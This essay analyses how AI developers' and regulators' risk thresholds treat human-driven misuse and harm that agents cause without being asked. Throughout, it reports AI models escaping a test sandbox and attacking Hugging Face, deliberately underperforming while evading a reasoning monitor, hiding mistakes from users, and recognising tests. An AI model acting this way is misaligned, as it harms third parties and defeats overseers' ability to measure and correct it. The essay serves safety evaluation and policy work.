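A model cannot cross any of these thresholds just by behaving badly. Even the two about misaligned systems describe what a model could do or where people use it. The model's behavior matters later, when the company chooses safeguards or decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

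### From helping novices to acting alone

OpenAI's High threshold in biology measures uplift in the strict sense, so it applies only when there is a person to help. It covers help that lets novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

A model can reach the Critical level in biology in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which again means helping a person. Or it can use connected tools and equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis process for a biological threat "without human intervention". That wording applies whether or not anyone told the model to do it.

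In cybersecurity, both levels concern automation. A model reaches High if, for example, it can run whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal, which describes a delegated attack almost exactly.

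Thresholds based on what a model can do on its own still apply when there is no attacker, but they measure only ability. A model with enough hacking skill would be rated Critical whether it regularly attacked strangers or never did.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category whose thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI requires these safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level. The company explained in 2025 that a model able to both hack and work independently for long periods might get past its sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

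A well-worded threshold can still fail to protect anyone if its safeguards apply at the wrong stage. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of those agents, High in cybersecurity, but the safeguard requirement concerned large-scale internal deployment, and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all training and other uses of models with tools.

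OpenAI's policy comes closest to describing agent-initiated harm in "Long-range Autonomy", a research category with no High or Critical level. The policy defines it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause the kind of harm a High threshold covers, "without being directed by a human". If a model with this ability is also High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. Two other research categories, on deliberately underperforming in tests and on undermining safeguards, cover "ability and propensity". They are the only categories in the policy defined partly by what a model tends to do.

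### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, its first for any model, and released Astra two days later.

OpenAI used automated tests, attacks on real software under expert supervision, and an outside assessment. None of them was an uplift trial.

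The automated test ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code and the fix, and has to build a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

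Sandbox Bench applies more directly to agents that act unasked. In its 22 challenges, a model must break software similar to what OpenAI uses in its internal systems, including programs that control what can leave a network. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. This ratio of 10 is not an uplift ratio, because it compares two models, and it is very uncertain because Sol succeeded only once.

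In the supervised attacks, OpenAI gave Astra widely used software to attack, along with standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts usually guide an agent by suggesting where to look and steering it away from dead ends, but OpenAI forbade them to contribute any knowledge or ideas. They could only check the results and keep the work safe. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack. It also took control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

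This design is nearly the opposite of an uplift study because, in Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, OpenAI measured the AI system alone and deliberately excluded the human contribution. It didn't test a group of experts working without Astra or a group using it as they normally would. Its threshold didn't require either group, because the Critical level concerns what the model can do without people. The lower-bound argument still suggests very large uplift, since few people could build such an attack in any amount of time.

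There is less evidence for the "many" part of the threshold. OpenAI's own experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular, the outside assessor, gave Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating therefore depends on what counts as "many" and "hardened", which OpenAI doesn't define. OpenAI's policy allows it to judge the evidence as a whole, and a cautious reading makes sense when a mistake could do so much harm. Testing attacks on more targets could have settled the matter, but adding human participants would not have.

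### A threshold for help, tested without people

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, where the wording does require help to a person. Yet the four tests it ran for that level also put questions to the model alone. They cover problems such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure, and OpenAI compares the model's score with a threshold taken from the scores of human experts:

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
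|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but it exceeded one of them only because OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer. That rule gives an upper limit on what the model knows, which is sensible if someone might get around the refusals.

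None of these scores measures what a novice could do with the model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that outscored experts on written tests made no clear difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. OpenAI calls its biology rating precautionary and acknowledges that further laboratory uplift studies might change it. Such studies would not affect whether Astra meets the definition of Critical in cybersecurity.

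OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical in biology after the model fell short on all four current tests of biological design, three of them new. A model could reach Critical either by designing a new threat or by making an already regulated one without human intervention. The tests are better evidence about the first route, since the second might require much less design skill.

### Two ways a Critical model could do harm

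After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI said it had to cover two pathways to severe harm. Malicious people might use the model to attack well-protected systems, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second could happen during development as well as after release.

OpenAI returns to uplift in its analysis of malicious users. In scenarios such as a major break-in at international financial institutions, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort that attackers need. For unauthorised actions, it considered what the model itself might do, such as gaining substantial access to a system without permission, evading security controls or attacking a real third party. That list includes no comparison with what a person could have done.

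Malicious users and agents that exceed their instructions also need different safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reserves some abilities for approved users. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration attack on a flaw, compared with 92% for approved security teams. Checking who the users are makes sense when the danger is a malicious user, but it does much less about an agent that exceeds its instructions, because that can happen even when a trustworthy security team is running the agent.

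OpenAI's policy lists several arguments a company could make that a model won't cause harm through misalignment. One is that the model can't carry out tasks by itself, but this can't be argued for a model rated Critical, which can work without people. The others are that the model is well aligned, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitoring would catch harmful actions in time, and that its access is too limited for it to do damage. Once a model crosses that capability threshold, the case for its safety therefore depends on how it tends to behave and on its environment.

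OpenAI did have evidence about propensity. Astra made no attempts in the test with decoy targets. OpenAI also ran the model in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own staff's programming tasks, and monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful, but the baseline is an earlier model whose behaviour OpenAI was trying to improve on, so Astra's rate could still be too high.

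Thresholds are also harder to apply when the model being tested is the suspected source of harm, because the model, unlike a human attacker, might lower its own score. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if the model tried it. The models were instructed to deceive, so these results measure ability rather than tendency. But a capability threshold is only reliable if the score reflects what the model can do, and that is least certain for the kind of model that might cause harm unasked.

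OpenAI's policy prescribes a halt to development at the Critical level, but OpenAI never halted development completely. In August, it paused any work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest. It had also suspended some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI has since moved towards judging models by their conduct, though its published thresholds do not yet reflect this. In August it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its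 standards.

OpenAI also began to disclose misconduct that falls short of a security breach. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the first six cases included models that hid mistakes from users and left instructions for future versions of themselves. OpenAI cautioned that the reports don't show how common such behaviour is. They can reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to test for, but they don't count the runs without misconduct, so they can't be used to calculate a rate to compare with a threshold.

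### Anthropic's threshold for access

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds both assume that people are seeking a weapon. One covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon. The other covers models that could stand in for a leading specialist on a well-funded team, though the model would still be working for people who wanted the weapon.

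Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems does not require a human attacker. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. They must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the threshold currently applies mainly to systems used widely inside AI companies, where they might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

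Most capability thresholds describe a model wherever it runs, but this one also depends on how people use the model, so Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". The same model could be below the threshold at a small firm that uses it to draft letters and above it at an AI company that lets it edit training code. In the earlier formula for harm without an attacker, reliance and access correspond to opportunity, and the capacity for deception helps determine the chance of success. The threshold leaves out propensity because it concerns what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

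Anthropic considers propensity when it sets out what a developer should then demonstrate. For the weapons that people with basic training might make, the developer should argue that users "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which compares the likelihood with and without the model. For misaligned systems, the developer should argue that they "will not carry out sabotage" of the kind described. It could support this by showing that the systems cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, that they have no tendency to deceive people, or that code reviews and monitoring would stop them.

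These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them if its competitors do not. For misaligned systems, Anthropic itself plans to report on their capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also expects to keep meeting the industry standard but does not guarantee this, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

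The severity requirement also leaves out lesser harms. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, it caused real harm but came nowhere near permanently raising the odds of a global catastrophe. Under this threshold, the incident matters mainly as evidence against any claim that the model has no tendency to deceive or attack.

### What Google counts when it accepts a risk

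Google defines its misuse thresholds as uplift relative to a world without generative AI. When a model reaches one, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may consider what other public models offer. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google can therefore find a model's risk acceptable even though it reaches the threshold, because the two assessments can use different baselines.

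For AI research and misalignment, the corresponding list of considerations leaves out other companies' models and refers to the model's propensities instead:

| | Misuse | AI research and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| What other public models offer | Yes | Not listed |
| The model's own propensities | Not listed | Yes |
| Uses that need an acceptable level of risk | External release | External release and high-risk internal use |
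| Security compared with similar models | Yes | Yes |

Google doesn't explain the change, but it makes sense, because rival models substitute for one another only when there is an attacker to choose between them. Without an attacker, the risks from each company's misaligned agent add up, so it would be both a miscalculation and ethically wrong for a company to accept the risk from its own agent because a competitor had a similar one. However, Google's lists are only examples, so the policy doesn't forbid comparisons with rival models.

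The change also means Google needs different evidence. It can learn what rival models offer by testing them or reading about them, but it can only establish its own model's propensities by observing how the model behaves in situations that resemble real use.

A model's propensities are hardest to judge at the stealth threshold, where Google relies on that judgement most. A model reaches this threshold when it can discover and use details of its situation and get around basic oversight, to the point where Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google may still accept the risk, even without judging that safeguards have reduced it enough, if it considers the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would lead to significant harm. But a model that can work out details of its situation may also be able to recognise a test, which makes test results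 weaker evidence of its propensities. Google could partly address this by monitoring models in ordinary use.

For both kinds of risk, Google may still judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches or exceeds what other companies provide for similar models. This makes some sense for theft by people, because a thief can steal from whichever company has the weakest defences. But Google also notes that security guards against a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. A rival's weak security doesn't make that less likely or less harmful. Here the policy applies reasoning about human attackers to a case that may not involve one.

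### The law in California and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, lets companies set their own capability thresholds. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by outcome, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

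To meet the law's threshold, the model must also do one of three things. The first is giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

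The part about weapons describes help to a person, and the law sets a baseline for that help by excluding information that people can find in substantially the same form from a public source other than an AI model. The law makes no such comparison for unsupervised conduct. It refers to a human there only to determine whether the act would be a crime if a human had done it, which may be difficult because crimes such as theft usually depend on intent.

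Whether an agent was supervised is also a separate question from whether anyone intended the harm. A criminal might tell an agent to rob a bank's customers and then leave it unsupervised, or a company's unmonitored agent might attack strangers without being told to. The law treats both as conduct by the model. This avoids having to decide how much a person must contribute before an attack counts as theirs, but it leaves open how much monitoring counts as meaningful. The attack on Hugging Face had no known consequences on the scale the law requires, but a developer might still have to consider whether a similar attack could have them.

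SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no injury or damage results. The rule applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is closer to a true conduct threshold than anything in the table of company policies.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, names loss of control as one of four systemic risks and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition includes no attacker and no comparison with life before AI. By contrast, the Code describes the risks from weapons and cyberattacks as lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage that attacks can do. Under the Code,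 companies are to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how the company meets both sets of rules. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. They combine skill at long, complex tasks with the ability to escape detection. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At the third, monitoring can't reliably establish whether the model is evading human control.

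The Code would have let OpenAI include propensity, but these tiers mainly describe what a model can do. A highly capable model that could deceive its monitors would be in the top tier even if it never did so, while a less capable one that repeatedly tried to escape and was always caught could remain in the lowest.

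## Is this still uplift, or a different quantity with thresholds of its own?

Companies and lawmakers already write separate rules for models that help attackers and for agents that misbehave, but that doesn't settle whether the two are versions of the same thing. Scientists ask a similar question about any measurement when they check its construct validity, which is whether it measures the thing it is named for. A maths exam in difficult English has less construct validity than one in plain English, because a low score could mean that the student reads badly.

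Researchers can check this in two ways. Measures of the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity), and measures of different things should sometimes give different results (discriminant validity). For example, two bathroom scales should rank people in the same order, while a scale and a height chart should sometimes rank them differently.

### Do AI tests measure what they are named for?

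*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had either a contested definition of the concept they were supposed to measure or no definition. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured that concept.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, eight of which they dropped as unsuitable. They ran 53 models, ranked them on each benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently, so a model that did well on one test of bias might do badly on another. Capability benchmarks ranked the models in much the same way even when their labels differed, as with tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge.

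One popular bias test mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly, and rankings on this test matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. Weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately.

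Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. This matters for research on agents because much of the evidence comes from hacking exercises. Two such exercises might agree because they share a format, even if one is meant to measure ability and the other propensity.

Studies of uplift can disagree too. CSIS contrasts two experiments with novices in biology. In one, people with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI had no significant effect on how many people finished the core tasks. Both measured uplift in the strict sense, but uplift in writing plans may differ from uplift in laboratory work.

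Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would hold up outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last of these. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the 2026 attacks on real companies.

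Ideally, researchers would rank many models by human uplift, by how often the models complete attacks alone, and by how often they attack unasked, then see which rankings match. There are too few human trials to do that, but researchers can still ask which of these measures could rank models differently. There are three positions on this question.

### Autonomy as the limit of uplift

One position is that uplift still applies when an agent takes over the whole task. An AI system might do half the work of an attack, then 90%, then everything except choosing the target. Even if the person gives only a single instruction, they still want the harm and can cause it more easily than before. It would be strange to stop calling this uplift when the attacker is getting the most help.

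CSIS compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder towards a gate, beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible. The attacker's skills, money and equipment are rungs already in place, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A government laboratory may need only one or two more, while a beginner needs many. An autonomous agent could supply most or all of them, but in this comparison it would still be helping a person carry out an attack.

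*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it could make difficult stages of an attack much cheaper. The paper proposes measuring this by tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defined both its "cyber uplift" and "cyber autonomy" levels by how much a model reduced the cost of attacks. A model reached the uplift level if it cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, and the autonomy level if it drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, for example through full automation. Google's April 2026 version has a single cyber level, defined by uplift.

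None of these sources argues outright that autonomy is the limit of uplift, so this case is a reconstruction from them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack takes $100,000 of skilled labour and that running an AI system for it costs $1,000. The attack then costs $51,000 if the system does half of the labour, $11,000 if it does 90%, and $1,000 if it does everything. The cost falls smoothly, with no break at full autonomy. A ratio of costs also captures the benefit to an expert team that always succeeds, whose uplift ratio U would stay at 1.

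The argument applies only when AI makes an attack easier for someone who wants to carry it out. OpenAI's testers didn't want to attack Hugging Face, so making an attack easier didn't help them.

### Agent-initiated harm as a separate quantity

The opposing position is that harm nobody asked for needs its own measure. There is no attacker to compare with and without AI, and the amount of harm depends on the agent's propensity to cause it as well as its ability.

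*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) provides evidence that propensities differ from abilities and can vary separately from them. More ability generally helps with a task, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. In one example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently in predictable ways across four propensities, including risk aversion, though none of the four was a tendency to attack people.

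In OpenAI's test with decoy targets, the more capable Astra attacked less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish how the propensity to attack varies with capability, and OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer can reduce a model's propensity to attack without reducing its ability to do so.

The safeguards also differ. Google lists measures against misuse such as verifying users, moderating accounts and blocking the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. For misalignment, it lists limiting what the model can do, monitoring and auditing it, and training it to behave better.

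Other authors make a similar distinction. Rodriguez and colleagues list "novel risks from autonomous systems" separately from uplift in attackers' skills and uplift in the speed and scale of their attacks, but their examples of novel risks still seem to assume an attacker. CSIS says that alignment tests check whether a system will behave as intended, while dangerous-capability tests measure how much power it gives people and how many people it removes from the work. Neither argues that unasked harm is a separate quantity in the full sense used here, so this argument is also partly a reconstruction.

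Uplift and the harm that agents cause without a human attacker can be separate quantities and still depend on the same skills. The hacking skill that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face would be just as useful to a criminal. A developer who improves that skill raises both the harm that attackers can do and the harm that each attempt an agent makes unasked is likely to cause.

### One total, measured in parts

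Evaluators could also treat the two as different and still add them together. Marginal risk is not defined by who causes the harm. They could use different methods to estimate the extra harm done by attackers and the harm done by agents unasked, then add the results in dollars or lives.

This position is a reconstruction too, though Google comes close to it in practice. For both misuse and misalignment, the company judges whether a release would increase the likelihood of harm by an acceptable amount, but considers different evidence in each case.

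In the earlier worked example, attackers caused $10m of damage a year without AI and $30m with it, while agents caused another $10m without being asked to. Total damage with AI was $40m, $30m more than the baseline and four times as much. We can calculate that ratio only because attackers caused some damage without AI, so the baseline is above zero.

The total is useful for deciding whether to release a system, but not for choosing safeguards. Suppose the company checks its users' identities and prevents half of the extra misuse. The checks would save $10m in this example. With the same total and ratio, they would save $15m if attackers had caused all of the extra $30m, and nothing if agents had caused all of it.

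Evaluators would also have to count each incident only once. When Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, they could have counted the damage as misuse or as unasked harm, but not both. If the estimate of unasked harm could be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars, the total could be too, even with a precise estimate of misuse.

### Where the measures come apart

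An assisted attack counts as uplift under all three positions, so that case can't help us choose between them. A delegated attack supports the view that autonomy is the extreme case of uplift, since somebody wants the harm and the agent makes it easier or cheaper. Agent-initiated harm supports the view that we need a separate quantity.

Two hypothetical systems show how far the measures can diverge. One is a tutor that explains each step and finds mistakes but can't finish an attack alone. The other is an operator that finishes every attack it starts.

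| | Tutor | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% | 100% |
| Novices without AI | 2% | 2% |
| Novices with AI | 40% | 100% |
| **Uplift ratio for novices** | **20** | **50** |
| Experts without AI | 95% | 95% |
| Experts with AI | 95% | 100% |
| **Uplift ratio for experts** | **1** | **1.05** |

An end-to-end score does not measure uplift, although a high score still sets a lower bound on it. The tutor makes novices 20 times as likely to succeed despite an end-to-end score of zero, while the operator has a perfect score but barely improves the experts' chances.

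Suppose the operator has two versions. One attacks only when somebody tells it to, and the other also attacks unasked in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary jobs. Every figure in the table would be the same for both, so even a perfect uplift study would not reveal the difference. The tutor, by contrast, provides a great deal of uplift but could not complete an attack by itself, even if it tried.

The best reason to treat agent-initiated harm as a separate quantity is that it can fall while uplift rises, or rise while uplift falls. "Uplift" can reasonably include delegated attacks, because the attacker's abilities still increase. Extending the word to harm nobody asked for would give two different quantities the same name. Both can still be counted in total expected harm.

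### What a separate threshold has to specify

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on how much of each would be dangerous. Companies base their thresholds on different proxies for the risk, and thresholds for single capabilities usually don't reflect what several could do in combination.

A developer could instead set a limit on the harm itself. It would have to specify which harms count, how severe they are, how often the agent attempts them, how often an attempt would succeed, what the agent can reach and how many times people run it. It would also have to show that its tests can detect attempts as rare as the limit requires.

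This invented threshold starts from the damage a company is willing to accept:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Severity | Break-ins at outside companies, costing $5m each |
| Tolerated harm | $1m a year |
| Ability | 20% of attempts succeed |
| Access and scale of use | 1 million runs a year with internet access |
| Propensity | At most 1 attempt per million runs |
| Detection | About 3 million test runs without an attempt |

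The limit on propensity follows from the rows above it. One attempt a year with a 20% chance of causing $5m of damage gives an expected harm of $1m a year. If there are a million runs a year, one attempt a year is a rate of 1 in a million.

If any of the other numbers changes, the limit does too. If customers ran the agent ten times as often, the limit would fall to one attempt per 10 million runs. If a new version succeeded every time, it would be one per 5 million. Removing internet access from nine out of ten runs would allow a rate ten times as high in the rest, assuming the agent can't break in without it. A company that checked its threshold only at release could exceed it later simply because the product became popular.

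Severity depends partly on how hard it is to stop the consequences of an incident. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme that includes this factor, called persistence. An agent that breaks into a company and stops when its run ends is less dangerous than one that leaves working copies of itself behind, even if the initial damage is the same.

The threshold should count attempts as well as successes. In this example, attempts are five times as common as successful break-ins, so testers would need fewer runs to find them. Counting only successes would also make the agent look safer when a vigilant outsider happened to stop its attacks.

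### How rare an event can a test rule out?

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times, each run is independent, and they see no harmful act. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. Over a million similar runs, that would allow up to 10,000 harmful acts. This is an upper limit and not a forecast, since the true number could be zero, but 300 clean runs can't rule it out. A good approximation for any number of clean runs, n, is 3 / n:

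| Clean runs | Highest rate the test can't rule out | Harmful acts in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to defend safety tests against claims that they are nearly worthless. A clean result on a well-known set of 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but weak evidence about rarer harms. Getting 520 clean results would be 77% as likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so it would hardly help to decide between those two rates.

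These calculations fail if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the task. The testers then have 10 independent results rather than 300, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one of OpenAI's published results came from repeated runs of a single task. It also warns that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero events. A company that rounds to the nearest percentage point would report 4 harmful acts in 1,000 runs as 0%.

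Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter before an uplift study begins, and conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if their results rule out one that large. Failing to find a significant effect is not enough. The same standard would suit tests for harm that nobody asked the agent to cause, where it means publishing the maximum acceptable rate of such harm before testing begins.

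Tests that better separate dangerous models from acceptable ones can reduce the number of runs needed. Kaur describes a hypothetical procedure that draws harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One clean run, meaning one without harmful behaviour, would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test of whether a model's rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. OpenAI's decoy targets may work in a similar way. But such a test doesn't give the rate of harmful behaviour in ordinary use unless we also know how often ordinary jobs resemble the test.

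Another option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when the answer they got was safe. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added prompts, so they could estimate it for a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for a threshold, since the true risk could be 1 in 100,000 when the forecast is 1 in a million.

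Testers may also miss kinds of harm they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a researcher sees will belong to a species not seen before. The classic version divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If five kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs of an agent, the estimated chance that the next run would show a new kind would be about 0.5%.

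Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't stay valid under repeated checking, because the developer can stop when the result happens to look good. Their method still requires someone to decide when two failures are of the same kind, and it covers only the kinds of task in the test.

### Propensity depends on the situation

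A limit on propensity may seem pointless if a model has no single propensity to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised attempts was nearly 20 times as high in OpenAI's test as in AISI's. Kaur likewise argues that a harm rate is a property of the model, test procedure and scoring rule together.

Uplift is also "highly sensitive to context," as Vaccaro and colleagues put it, and they ask researchers to specify the conditions in advance. Thresholds for harm that nobody asked for could also specify conditions, with one limit for ordinary use and another for difficult situations, such as impossible tasks with open internet access.

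Some evidence suggests that developers can predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with older OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

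These were mostly predictions about chatbots, and agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and networks. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools that OpenAI's programming agents use. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses, a model asked to tell the real run from the simulated one was right only about half the time. But a simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Finding failures that rare would require monitoring after release.

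### Models may recognise the test

A low measured propensity is less reassuring if the model detected that it was being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

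Training can make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often but also became more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

More realistic tests help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of the risks it tests for arise in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model could therefore reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

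The direction of this bias is unclear. A model may behave better in a test to appear safe, but it may also take more risks if it treats everything as simulated. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Testers therefore can't simply adjust the measured rate up or down. They can report how often the model mentions being tested, compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest, and check the result against monitoring of real use.

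These problems also affect tests of ability, since a model might deliberately do badly. They are a reason to combine propensity tests with limits on access, which reduce harm even if the measured rate is wrong.

### Cost and discretion

A separate threshold could be very expensive to test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so three million such runs would cost about $500 million. Most jobs are shorter and cheaper, but no company is likely to repeat such a test for every release. Developers could first run a cheaper test of ability. If a model rarely completes harmful tasks even when told to, with a good scaffold and a large budget, they wouldn't need millions of runs to measure how often it attempts them unasked.

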